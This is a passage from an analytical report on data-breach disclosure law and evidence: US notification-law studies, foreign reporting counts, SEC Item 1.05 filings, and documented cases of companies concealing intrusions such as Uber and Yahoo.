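That description is too strong for the breach counts. The standard error Vaaler and Greenwood report implies a 95% range from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%. Their test for a negligible effect is also easy to pass. It treats anything smaller than 6.75 breaches per state per year as negligible. The Clearinghouse had only a little over 9,000 breaches in total, or roughly a dozen per state per year, so the test could treat even a halving of the count as negligible. Vaaler and Greenwood's own calculations suggest that they would need between 2.6 and 5.5 times as much data to measure the effect on counts properly, and they advise caution on this point.

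They consider whether more publicity could have hidden a real fall in breaches, but call this highly unlikely because the two changes would have to cancel out precisely. Their range is so wide, though, that a rough match would be enough. If breaches fell 20% and the share disclosed rose from 30% to 40%, the number of disclosed breaches would be only about 7% higher, well within their range.

An earlier working paper by Nieuwesteeg used the same database for 2005 to 2012. According to Vaaler and Greenwood's summary, it found that the laws significantly increased the number of notifications, although the overall rate of notification stayed extremely low. This is the closest the American research comes to measuring disclosure, and it supports the view that legal duties work. But Nieuwesteeg's "notifications" and Vaaler and Greenwood's "breaches" come from the same list of publicised incidents,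 and the two studies differ mainly in the years they cover and how they interpret the count.

Vaaler and Greenwood's results may not conflict with Nieuwesteeg's. When Vaaler and Greenwood restrict their data to 2005–2010, when most of the laws were new, their estimate becomes a rise of about 8%, with a range reaching 39%. Nieuwesteeg's reading of the count also seems more natural, because a notification law gives companies a reason to disclose more and is hard to see as a cause of more break-ins. If a law raises the count, the most likely reason is therefore more disclosure, whereas a flat count could have many explanations.

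*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) compared individual firms and found that breaches fell significantly after notification laws came in. The fall was larger at firms that relied more on sensitive customer data. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls, which suggests that their security really had improved.

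If the laws also led companies to disclose more, breaches fell by more than any count of known breaches would show. This makes the result harder to dismiss than a null result. Firms may instead have become better at hiding breaches, but that would not explain why they hired people and repaired their systems. Vaaler and Greenwood's range includes a fall of up to a quarter, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

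### Identity theft, audit fees and shop sales

Researchers can avoid the problem with breach counts by measuring something that doesn't depend on whether companies disclose breaches. Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft complaints that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The estimate was 5.7% in the pre-publication version, with a range from 1.7% to 9.8%, and only 2% in an even earlier one that used data up to 2007, according to Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

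A fall in identity theft is only indirect evidence about disclosure. It might happen because companies disclosed breaches and the people they notified froze their credit, but it might also happen because companies protected their data better. The timing weakly suggests that the letters mattered. In the pre-publication version, the effect appeared about a year after a law came into force, but not after six or eighteen months. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that people took precautions at first and then began to ignore the notices. They cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored a breach notification letter.

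The effect also doesn't seem to have lasted. Vaaler and Greenwood found a similar fall of about 5% for 2005–2010, but no significant change over the whole period to 2019. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari objects to treating the laws as equivalent, since they differ in who must be told, who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before notice is required. Kesari compares each state that adopted a law with a weighted blend of other states, a method called synthetic control. According to Vaaler and Greenwood, a working paper by Kesari using this method found results ranging from significant falls in identity theft to significant rises.

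Guo and Fluharty (2024), in *Mandatory Disclosure of Negative Events and Auditor Behavior*, write that breach laws "significantly increase cyber incident disclosure", citing two other studies. They measured audit fees themselves. Using 23,043 yearly observations of listed companies from 2002 to 2017, they found that fees rose by 6%, or about $126,000 per company, after a law took effect. In one of the cited studies, Romanosky and colleagues show recorded breaches rising but warn readers not to draw conclusions from the increase. In the other, *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, Ashraf and Sunder (2023) mainly examine whether the laws reduce risk for shareholders.

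The claim may still be right. Guo and Fluharty found no sign that auditors did better or more thorough work for the higher fees, and concluded that they were charging for the added risk that a client's breach would become public. This suggests that auditors, at least, expected more disclosure.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tests whether customers desert a company that admits a breach. Supporters of disclosure laws expect them to, and expect companies to improve their security for fear of this. In September 2014 the public learned that criminals had taken 56 million payment card numbers from Home Depot, the largest home improvement retailer in the United States. Hydari and colleagues obtained 20 weeks of debit card sales for 302 Home Depot stores. They compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with the 114 that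 weren't, reasoning that angry customers could only leave if they had somewhere else to go.

Hydari and colleagues found no sign that customers left Home Depot after the breach. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about 16%, but the number of store visits is unlikely to have dropped by more than 5%. They conclude that notification laws may be ineffective because customers don't impose the penalty the laws rely on. But the finding could be good news for disclosure, because a company loses less by admitting a breach if customers mostly forgive it. Its main concerns would then be lawsuits and regulators. However, a study of one chain over one autumn can't show whether the same is true for a bank or a hospital. The breach also came to light through the journalist Brian Krebs rather than a notification law, and Home Depot apparently hadn't known about it before he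 reported it.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Period | Result after a law | Could a change in disclosure alone produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nieuwesteeg | Publicised breaches | 2005–2012 | Significant rise | Yes |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | Publicised breaches, by state | 2005–2019 | About 4% lower, not significant | Yes, if it offset a change in breaches |
| Kim and colleagues | Breaches at individual firms | While states were adopting laws | Significant fall | Only if firms disclosed less |
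| Romanosky and colleagues | Identity theft complaints | 2002–2009 | 6.1% lower | Yes, if people acted on the notices |
| Guo and Fluharty | Audit fees | 2002–2017 | 6% higher | Yes, if auditors expected it |
| Hydari and colleagues | Home Depot sales and visits | 2014 | No detectable change after the breach became public | Not a test of a law |

Recent work still uses the state laws to study financial questions. *The Effect of Data Breach Disclosure Laws on Analysts' Forecasts* (Song, 2026), for example, applies the same method to the accuracy of stock analysts' predictions. None of this work directly estimates how much the laws increase disclosure.

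### Penalties, lawsuits and deadlines

If companies disclose only when silence is expensive, tougher state laws should have stronger effects. The fines were often small. The version of Romanosky and colleagues' paper with data to 2009 lists maximum civil penalties of $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas, $25,000 in Connecticut and Idaho, and $500,000 in Florida, though many states set no maximum. The researchers classed a law as strict if it required notice whenever someone had acquired the data, covered government bodies as well as companies, and let affected people sue. They found that strict laws reduced identity theft no more than weak ones.

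Vaaler and Greenwood also found no effect on breach counts from laws that let people sue over late notification, but that estimate is too imprecise to be of much use, since it is compatible with anything from a 42% fall to more than a doubling. Requiring companies to notify the state attorney general made no detectable difference either.

Buckman and colleagues got a much more striking result when they used the Clearinghouse's data for 2005 to 2016 to follow organizations after their first publicised breach. Provisions that made a breach more costly were associated with up to 50% fewer subsequent breaches. They interpret this as deterrence, meaning that organizations facing harsher consequences worked harder to prevent a second breach.

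But their data contain only the breaches that became public. An organization that was recently harmed by disclosing one breach has a stronger reason to hide the next, and if the share of breaches disclosed halved, the data would look the same as if the number of breaches had halved. The organization may also look less hard for intruders, as the Lifeboat Foundation piece predicted, so that breaches go uncounted without anyone deciding to hide them. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* describes an older version of that argument from economics, in which sellers who must publish bad test results choose not to run the tests.

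A penalty for suffering a breach therefore discourages companies from reporting it, because they are punished only if people find out, while a penalty for keeping quiet encourages them to report. American law often mixes the two, since a notice that satisfies the regulator can also alert people who want to sue over the breach. Researchers who code a state's law as "strict" or "not strict" can't tell which kind of penalty is affecting disclosure.

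None of these studies isolates the effect of a deadline. Regulators sometimes punish late reporting. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020 for failing to report a breach promptly, according to a notice on Columbia Law School's blog. But one fine doesn't show whether a 72-hour limit brings in more reports than a 30-day one. The shorter limit might bring in the same reports earlier, with less information in them.

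### Before and after in Australia and Europe

Comparing notifications before and after a country makes reporting compulsory is a cruder test, because there is no control group, but the changes are so large that this matters less. Australia's privacy regulator received 114 voluntary notifications in the year to June 2017. Reporting became compulsory in February 2018, and the regulator received 964 notifications in the twelve months from April 2018, about eight times as many. Even if breaches had risen by half, organizations would have had to become more than five times as likely to report one.

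Reports of personal data breaches to Britain's Information Commissioner's Office rose from around 3,300 in the year from April 2017 to around 14,000 in roughly the year after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Breaches are very unlikely to have quadrupled in that time, so much of the increase was probably due to more reporting.

The Dutch figures show that a duty to report doesn't fully explain the increase in reports. The Netherlands had required breach reports since 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, yet reports to its data protection authority doubled from about 10,000 in 2017 to about 21,000 in 2018. The GDPR brought much larger potential fines and a lot of publicity. Either could have persuaded organizations to report breaches they were already required to report, or to report trivial mistakes as a precaution. The British regulator closed most of its early cases without requiring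 the organization to do anything further, which suggests that much of the increase came from minor incidents.

These figures also cover much more than intrusions. Only about 60% of the Australian notifications in the first full year concerned malicious or criminal attacks, and most of the rest came from human error. The Australian total stayed fairly level after the initial jump and was about 1,100 in 2024. Once the duty was no longer new, a change from one year to the next could reflect a change in either breaches or reporting, as in the American counts.

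Australia's duty to report ransom payments began in May 2025, but its effect on disclosure can't be measured because no comparable count exists from before then. Its figures should be more reliable than those from a breach law in one respect, because a company knows whether it has paid a ransom but may never notice an intruder. They would still leave out every victim that refused to pay.

NIS2 replaced an earlier EU directive that already required some essential services to report incidents. It covers many more organizations, so a rise in reported incidents would partly reflect the wider coverage. Member states were supposed to apply it from October 2024, but the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline. Because countries have applied the directive at different times, much as American states adopted their breach laws at different times, researchers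 could compare them in the same way if national authorities published incident counts using a common definition.

### Public notices and confidential reports

The American studies provide little evidence about confidential reports like those CIRCIA would require, because they examine laws that make companies write to their customers. Most of the effects they test for depend on somebody outside the company reading the letter. The Australian and British figures are a better guide, since they count reports to regulators that mostly don't publish them. Based on those figures, CISA will probably receive several times as many reports once the duty begins.

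It is uncertain how far the comparison applies, because some differences between the laws make reporting less likely under CIRCIA and others make it more likely. A British company that fails to report a serious breach must usually also hide it from the people affected, any of whom might complain. If an intruder disrupts a pipeline operator's network without touching personal data, the operator may have no customers to notify, so it can more easily stay silent. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for failing to notify, while CIRCIA relies on subpoenas. But CIRCIA's safe harbour keeps the report itself out of court, which removes one of the main reasons not to report.

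The start of mandatory reporting could also mislead anyone tracking AI-assisted intrusions. If CIRCIA takes effect while attackers are using AI more, the law will make reports to CISA jump, and AI-related reports will probably jump with them. Reports could rise fivefold in the first year even if the attacks did not change.

CIRCIA will also apply to every covered organization in the country at once, so researchers won't have early and late states to compare. They could instead compare companies just below the rule's size limits, which will still be free to report or not, with slightly larger ones in the same industry, which will have to report. If CISA published how many reports it received from each group before and after the rule took effect, the difference between the two groups' changes would give a fair estimate of how many reports the requirement added.

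## What listed companies tell investors

A listed company's disclosures to investors about an attack are public, unlike the confidential reports that CIRCIA would require. Disclosing an attack may lower the company's share price, and investors can rarely discover one by themselves, so managers have a motive to keep quiet and a fair chance of concealing it.

### Attacks that companies kept quiet

Accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne looked for attacks that companies had kept from investors. They compared attacks that US listed companies announced between 2010 and 2015 with attacks exposed by outsiders, often customers or the hackers themselves (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). LinkedIn, for example, acknowledged a breach after hackers had published its users' passwords.

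Their 2018 study covers 276 attacks on 156 companies. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders found out, or at the same time. The researchers classed 47 attacks as withheld because the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until someone else exposed the attack. Outsiders also exposed the remaining 86, but the company either called the attack immaterial or ignored the reports. The researchers treated these two responses as equivalent.

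In the month after the news, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% for attacks that companies had disclosed and 3.56% for attacks they had withheld, after adjusting for the market. Over the first three days, the falls were 0.33% and 1.47%. The researchers concluded that companies announce their milder attacks and hide the severe ones.

They also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before a company discloses an attack. Investors can't distinguish a company that is hiding an attack from one that hasn't had one, so in theory they slightly mark down every company that reports none. The markdown equals the chance that the company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. If the chance is 10% and hidden attacks cost 4% of a company's value on average, the markdown is 0.4%. A manager then does better to disclose an attack that cost the company 0.3% of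 its value and to stay silent about one that cost 3%.

The cut-off between the two equals the markdown, so dividing it by the average hidden damage gives the chance investors assign to an attack having happened. The researchers used 3.56% for the hidden damage. They assumed that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the cut-off, so they doubled the average fall after a disclosed attack to get a cut-off of 1.44%. Dividing 1.44% by 3.56% gives about 40%. They interpret this to mean that managers disclose an attack only when investors already see at least a 40% chance that one has happened. The figure is rough. It could be as low as 20% without the assumption of an even spread, and it is 69% when calculated from the companies' own damage estimates.

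The finding that companies hide their worst attacks is also less certain than the share prices suggest. Prices may have fallen partly because investors were punishing the secrecy, as the researchers acknowledge. On an independent severity index from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and disclosed ones 4.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Companies had no duty to announce immaterial attacks, which is a reason to exclude those 86 cases, but excluding them removed the mildest attacks from the exposed group, and the judgment that they were immaterial rested largely on the companies' own word. With those cases included, the average three-day fall for all 133 exposed attacks is about 0.34%, almost the same as for the disclosed attacks.

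The study omits attacks that nobody ever exposed. The theft of card numbers tends to come to light when criminals use the cards, but a spy who copies a company's designs has no reason to tell anyone. At least 47 attacks in the study stayed secret until an outsider intervened, but these could be half of all the attacks that companies withheld or a hundredth.

Extortion has since made some attacks harder to hide. In January 2026 the ransomware group World Leaks announced that it had published 1.4 terabytes of Nike's data, according to Insurance Journal's *FACTBOX-US Companies Reporting Cyber Incidents This Year* (2026). Two days later, Bloomberg News reported attacks on Bumble and Match Group. The companies may not have broken any rule, since the attacks may not have been material. But a company can expect an extortion group to name it if it refuses to pay, though paying may keep the group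 silent.

In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public. Managers were more likely to trade on an attack when disclosure was left to their judgment than when state law clearly required the company to report it. The SEC's current rule also leaves a good deal to managers' judgment.

### The four-day rule

During the years the researchers studied, SEC guidance told companies to disclose material attacks but set no fixed deadline. Since 18 December 2023, most listed companies have had to report a material incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact.

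The rule sets no dollar threshold for materiality, so each company must judge what a reasonable investor would want to know. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide, gives the example of the drug company Amgen, which reported an incident in July 2026. According to the guide, the incident was material because the exposed files included patients' health information and proprietary data, and unauthorised access to Amgen's cloud systems alone would not have been enough.

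The four business days for filing start only when the company decides that the incident is material. Navient, a student loan company, learned on 8 June 2026 of a ransomware attack on a law firm that held its borrowers' data. It judged the incident material on 29 June and filed on 2 July, according to the same vendor's *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*. Navient met the deadline even though it filed 24 days after learning of the attack.

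Companies may not unreasonably delay deciding whether an attack was material, though the rule doesn't set a number of days. A company that pays a ransom and gets its data back must still make that decision, according to SEC staff guidance summarised on JD Supra.

A company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it. AT&T obtained two such delays in 2024, after hackers took the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April and told investors in July.

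Companies can also announce an incident under Item 8.01, "Other Events", which is optional and has no deadline. At first, some used Item 1.05 for incidents they hadn't judged material. In May 2024 the director of the SEC's corporation finance division discouraged this, pointing out that the item's title is "Material Cybersecurity Incidents". *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review of the first year by the law firm Debevoise, found a clear shift to Item 8.01 afterwards.

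### Few filings, and little about AI

Few companies have reported incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) counted 11 by late March 2024, and Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found 15 more from April 2024 onwards. Their sum matches the 26 that *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) reports from Debevoise's data up to 11 February 2025. The latest total comes second-hand from the compliance website compliancehub.wiki, which summarises Debevoise's May 2026 update.

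| Period | Companies using Item 1.05 | Companies using Item 8.01 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to late March 2024 | 11 | Not given | Debevoise |
| April 2024 to February 2025 | 15 | 26 | Greenberg Traurig |
| December 2023 to 11 February 2025 | 26 | 28, all after the May 2024 statement | *Cyber Disclosure* |
| December 2023 to May 2026 | 29 | 50 | compliancehub.wiki |

Five companies appear in both columns of the last row, which leaves 74 different companies out of the several thousand the rule covers. At most 29 of the 74, or 39%, had told investors that an incident was material. The true share is probably lower, because some early filers under Item 1.05 hadn't reached that conclusion.

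If the two Debevoise totals are comparable, only three more companies used Item 1.05 in the fifteen months after February 2025, compared with 26 in the first fourteen months. The drop is sharp enough to suggest that Debevoise may have changed how it counts. Filings continued after May 2026, with Amgen, Navient and a company that had lost patient records all reporting material incidents within a few weeks of each other that summer.

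The filings don't always describe the damage. Debevoise noticed in the first 100 days that companies were disclosing incidents before they had analysed the financial impact. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) also found that companies reported quickly but were unwilling to give more than minimal detail. Greenberg Traurig was more positive, finding that recent filings, particularly those under Item 1.05, said more about the affected systems and data.

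Investors are unlikely to learn from these filings whether an attacker used AI. The rule doesn't require companies to disclose it, and it lets them omit technical details if disclosing those details would hamper their response. The vendor's summary of Navient's filing covers the dates, the borrowers' data and the effect on operations, but doesn't mention AI. The law firms' headline counts don't separate attacks that involved AI either. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* describes companies struggling to describe AI-related threats in detail while they are still working out the risks.

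Even if every company disclosed attackers' use of AI, the numbers would be too small to show a trend. About one new company a month, or twelve a year, has reported an incident under Item 1.05. If a quarter of those incidents involved AI, and the companies always recognised and disclosed this, there would be about three AI-assisted incidents a year. At that average, chance alone would produce six or more in about one year in twelve, so a doubling would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

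### Penalties and attempts to scrap the rule

In October 2024 the SEC penalised four technology companies for misleading investors about how the SolarWinds attackers had affected them. Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, and Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast paid about $1 million each. Unisys had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk, although it knew that intruders had got in twice and taken gigabytes of data. The companies made the statements before Item 1.05 existed, so the SEC relied on older rules against misleading investors.

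The SEC's order against Avaya also faulted the company for not disclosing that the attacker was probably working for a state. If the attacker's identity can matter to investors, a company that knows an AI agent broke in might have to disclose that too. But two of the five commissioners dissented from the penalties, arguing that the SEC was punishing companies for omitting immaterial details.

The SEC has had less success against SolarWinds itself. In October 2023 it sued the company and its head of security, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's defences. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including those about how SolarWinds announced the attack, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Many security executives and lawyers had called the case an overreach, according to Bloomberg Government, though lawyers still expected the SEC to scrutinise what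 companies disclose.

According to compliancehub.wiki, the SEC had never brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing as of May 2026. A company that decides a borderline incident is immaterial therefore runs little risk of a penalty unless the SEC starts bringing such cases.

In April 2026, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, or at least narrow it. They were responding to a review of the SEC's main disclosure requirements, which its chair, Paul Atkins, opened that January in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026). Atkins wanted companies to have to disclose only material information.

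In *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026), the trade associations argue, as CIRCIA's critics do, that reporting takes staff away from responding to the incident. They add that disclosing an incident too early can alert the attacker, and that shareholders can sue over early statements that turn out to be incomplete. They consider the Attorney General's power to delay disclosure too narrow and too complex to help much. If the SEC keeps the rule, they want it to cover only incidents that cause actual harm and material disruption.

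They object mainly to publicity. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that the same groups want Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of information about threats. They also say that investors would still learn about material incidents through other disclosure rules and Item 8.01. But Item 8.01 is optional, so without the rule companies could more easily leave out a borderline incident.

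The SEC had not changed Item 1.05 by early December 2026. Its main proposal from the review so far, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), covers executives' pay and would not change the annual cybersecurity disclosures.

### If attacks become ordinary

Disclosures could become rarer even if the rule doesn't change. In *Thought for the week* (November 2026), Brian Hengesbaugh, who heads the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advises companies to consider the surge in attacks when they decide whether an incident is material. He argues that an incident that was material a few years ago "might no longer reach those quantitative and qualitative standards today". This is one lawyer's opinion, and he cites no company that has reasoned this way, but companies ask lawyers like him for advice on this decision.

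The argument has some logic, because news of an attack should lower a share price less when investors already expect one. Suppose investors see a 5% chance that a retailer will suffer a serious attack this year, and an attack would cost 2% of its value. The share price already includes an expected loss of 0.1%, so news of an attack should lower it by another 1.9%. If the chance is 60%, the price already includes a loss of 1.2%, and the same news should lower it by only 0.8%. Customers may also grow more forgiving as breaches become routine, which would reduce the damage. Home Depot's customers seem to have been forgiving as early as 2014.

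However, investors have more to learn when attacks are common. If 5% of retailers have been hit, investors can safely assume that a given retailer is fine. If 60% have been hit, they can't guess which ones, and learning that one escaped should raise its shares by 1.2%. A 2% loss also costs shareholders just as much when competitors suffer it too. A company that treats a large loss as immaterial because everyone has them would be interpreting the materiality test too loosely.

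In the model that Amir, Levi and Livne used, by contrast, a wave of attacks should increase voluntary disclosures. When investors become more suspicious, they mark silent companies down further, so more companies gain by announcing what happened. Both effects could occur together if companies stop calling incidents material but announce them under Item 8.01 to reassure investors. A count of Item 1.05 filings alone would then show a fall.

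A modest increase in the threshold could hide a large increase in attacks, because costly attacks are rarer than less costly ones. If attacks that cost at least $20 million are half as common as those that cost at least $10 million, raising the threshold from $10 million to $20 million would keep the number of filings the same while attacks doubled. With a higher threshold, filings would fall despite the doubling.

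Other counts have been rising. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, has 80 entries for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Britain's data protection regulator recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, its highest quarterly figure (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Britain's reporting duty depends on the risk to people whose data has been exposed, and that risk is no smaller when other organizations have been attacked too.

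The SEC's 2024 statement and a change in counting are more likely explanations for the slowdown in Item 1.05 filings after February 2025 than Hengesbaugh's argument. The slowdown fits that argument, but it began well before the wave of attacks that prompted the piece. State breach notices would allow a better test, because companies have to send them whether or not an incident matters to investors. Researchers could group the notices that listed companies send each year by the number of people affected, then check what share of the incidents also led to an Item 1.05 filing. If that share fell for breaches of the same size, companies would have raised their threshold for filing.

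## How companies and public agencies conceal intrusions

A company can keep an intrusion out of public view without lying to anyone. It can end the investigation early, have its lawyers hear the findings by phone, or send customers a letter that leaves out what happened. The legality of this depends mostly on whether the company had a duty to report and whether anyone deceived an official. The known cases became public because the concealment failed, so they are a poor guide to how often it works.

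### Calling the attack something else

In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. In the code they found keys to Uber's data on Amazon's cloud service, and used them to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the federal appeals court's ruling in the case, Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as "research" under Uber's bug bounty programme, which paid outsiders for finding and reporting security flaws. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data.

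The label mattered because state breach laws generally cover driver's licence numbers. Uber had to notify people if criminals had taken theirs, but not if a researcher had found a flaw and reported it. Uber also had a more pressing reason to keep quiet, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a 2014 breach in which a hacker had used the same kind of key. After the second breach, Sullivan approved statements telling the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted, although the hackers had just downloaded some that wasn't. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan said the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach more than a year after it had happened.

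A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony committed by someone else. He received three years' probation. On appeal, he argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this argument in March 2025 and did not change its decision when it amended the ruling that November. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote that the verdict "underscores the importance of transparency even in failure situations" (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*).

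Sullivan's lawyers dispute that the agreement was a cover-up. Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), in *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, told the Supreme Court that 31 other people at Uber knew about the incident, including the then chief executive and the in-house lawyer handling the FTC case. They added that Uber had resolved more than 100 earlier incidents through the bug bounty programme, and that the trial judge had called the agreement "part of the ability to solve the problem". The government had also conceded that the obstruction law requires a link between the defendant's conduct and the investigation, a requirement the trial judge had not explicitly stated to the jury. The justices declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026), so the convictions stand.

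The lawyers' argument for the agreement is reasonable, because identifying the hackers and getting them to promise to delete the data may have protected the drivers. But that doesn't explain what Sullivan told Khosrowshahi or the FTC. If 32 people knew about the breach and none of them told the FTC for a year, a large company can apparently conceal an intrusion without much internal secrecy.

Probably few other executives risk similar convictions. The obstruction charge required a pending federal investigation, and misprision requires an act of concealment as well as silence. If nobody is investigating the company, a security chief who only stays silent about an intrusion probably commits neither crime, though the company may still break a notification law.

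### Ending the investigation early

Most notification duties depend on a finding, such as that an intruder copied personal data. A company that never makes the finding may never have the duty. Many systems delete their logs after a few weeks or months, so the company can rebuild the affected machines, get back to work and let the logs expire without having to delete them itself.

Yahoo's security team knew by December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts that year, but the company didn't tell the public until September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. A committee of Yahoo's board later concluded that the legal team had known enough in 2014 to justify a much fuller inquiry and hadn't pursued it. It did not conclude that anyone had intentionally suppressed information.

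That last finding is why this method is hard to punish. An outsider can't easily tell a deliberate decision to stop looking from a shortage of money, skill or interest, and even the people who made the decision may sometimes be unsure why they stopped. A company may also have honest reasons to stop, since investigators charge by the hour and customers want the service back.

### Keeping the findings with the lawyers

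American law protects confidential communications between lawyers, their clients, and consultants whom a lawyer hires to help give legal advice. A related rule protects documents prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. People who sue over a breach can usually demand an incident responder's report if the company hired the responder itself, but the report may stay confidential if the company's outside lawyer hired the responder. This protection, known as privilege, covers communications and documents but not the underlying facts, so the company must still meet any duty to report.

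Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how legal privilege affects investigations. They held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They spoke to lawyers at 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and to investigators at 65% of the security companies with similar ties. They took notes instead of recording because early conversations suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or unwilling to take part. They then sent their findings to all interviewees and asked for corrections.

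None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers attributed the lack of reports to recent court decisions, especially a 2020 ruling that made the bank Capital One give an investigator's report to customers who were suing it. One lawyer said about 75% of cases led to a written report before that ruling, and at most 25% did afterward.

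When investigators did write a report, lawyers influenced its wording and contents. One lawyer told them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a server vulnerable. Many lawyers also kept security recommendations out of reports, because a client that ignored one would look negligent if another attacker exploited the same weakness.

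Lawyers were more willing to ask for a written report when the victim had good security or the incident had affected nobody, and less willing when the victim had been careless or expected a lawsuit. The written record of AI-assisted intrusions will therefore overrepresent well-defended victims and harmless incidents, which makes it more misleading than if reports were lost at random. If AI agents mostly succeed against organizations with poor security, the investigations that would show this are the least likely to produce a written report.

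The lawyers also routinely refused to give written material about a breach to insurers, regulators or the police, in case a court ruled that sharing it waived privilege. CIRCIA removes this worry for reports to CISA, because filing one doesn't waive privilege, but a company can still report only what somebody wrote down or remembers.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. Their sample also leans towards law firms that get work from insurers, and lawyers who depended on that work were especially likely to forbid reports. Still, lawyers run a large share of investigations. CrowdStrike, a security company that Schwarcz and colleagues cite, said outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

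Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was good enough. The investigators mostly disagreed, and compared passing technical recommendations through a lawyer to the children's game of telephone. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) are more worried about the pressure on privilege, which they say exposes victims to more risk. Their main example is the SEC's attempt to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that had itself been hacked. These positions are compatible. If lawyers stopped asking for reports because a court ordered the disclosure of one, more such rulings would probably leave even less in writing.

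### Paying for silence

A victim that pays a ransom can buy the key to its encrypted files and a promise that the attacker won't publish what it stole. Travelex, a currency exchange company, paid hackers about $2.3 million after a ransomware attack at the end of 2019. The company at first blamed planned maintenance on its website, but it couldn't hide the attack for long because staff at its counters had to work with pen and paper. The payment stayed secret until The Wall Street Journal reported it in April 2020.

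Some attackers now try to keep the intrusion quiet. *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026), a post for the security company Bitdefender, describes attackers who contact only the IT team instead of putting a ransom note on every screen. They offer a clean recovery and promise to tell nobody. An IT manager could then hide the attack from the company's lawyers and directors, as well as from the public.

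The promise may be worth little, and a company that has paid to hide an intrusion has also given the attacker something new to threaten it with. Nicholas Jackson of Bitdefender says in the same post that attackers are increasingly likely to threaten to tell regulators if a victim doesn't pay. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV carried out such a threat against MeridianLink, a software company, by complaining to the SEC that it had failed to disclose the attack.

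Paying a ransom usually isn't illegal in the United States unless the recipient is under sanctions. A company that pays and judges that no personal data was at risk may not have to report anything, unless it is subject to Australia's requirement to report ransom payments or to CIRCIA's once that takes effect.

### Late notices and notices without a cause

Conduent, which processes payments and records for health insurers and state governments, discovered in January 2025 that intruders had been in its network since October 2024. In October 2025 it began writing to the people affected, whose number eventually passed ten million. Companies usually explain such delays by saying they had to work out whose data was in the stolen files, which can take months when the files came from hundreds of clients. That explanation is often true, but many state laws let a company finish this work before it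 sends any letters, so outsiders can't tell a slow review from a deliberate delay.

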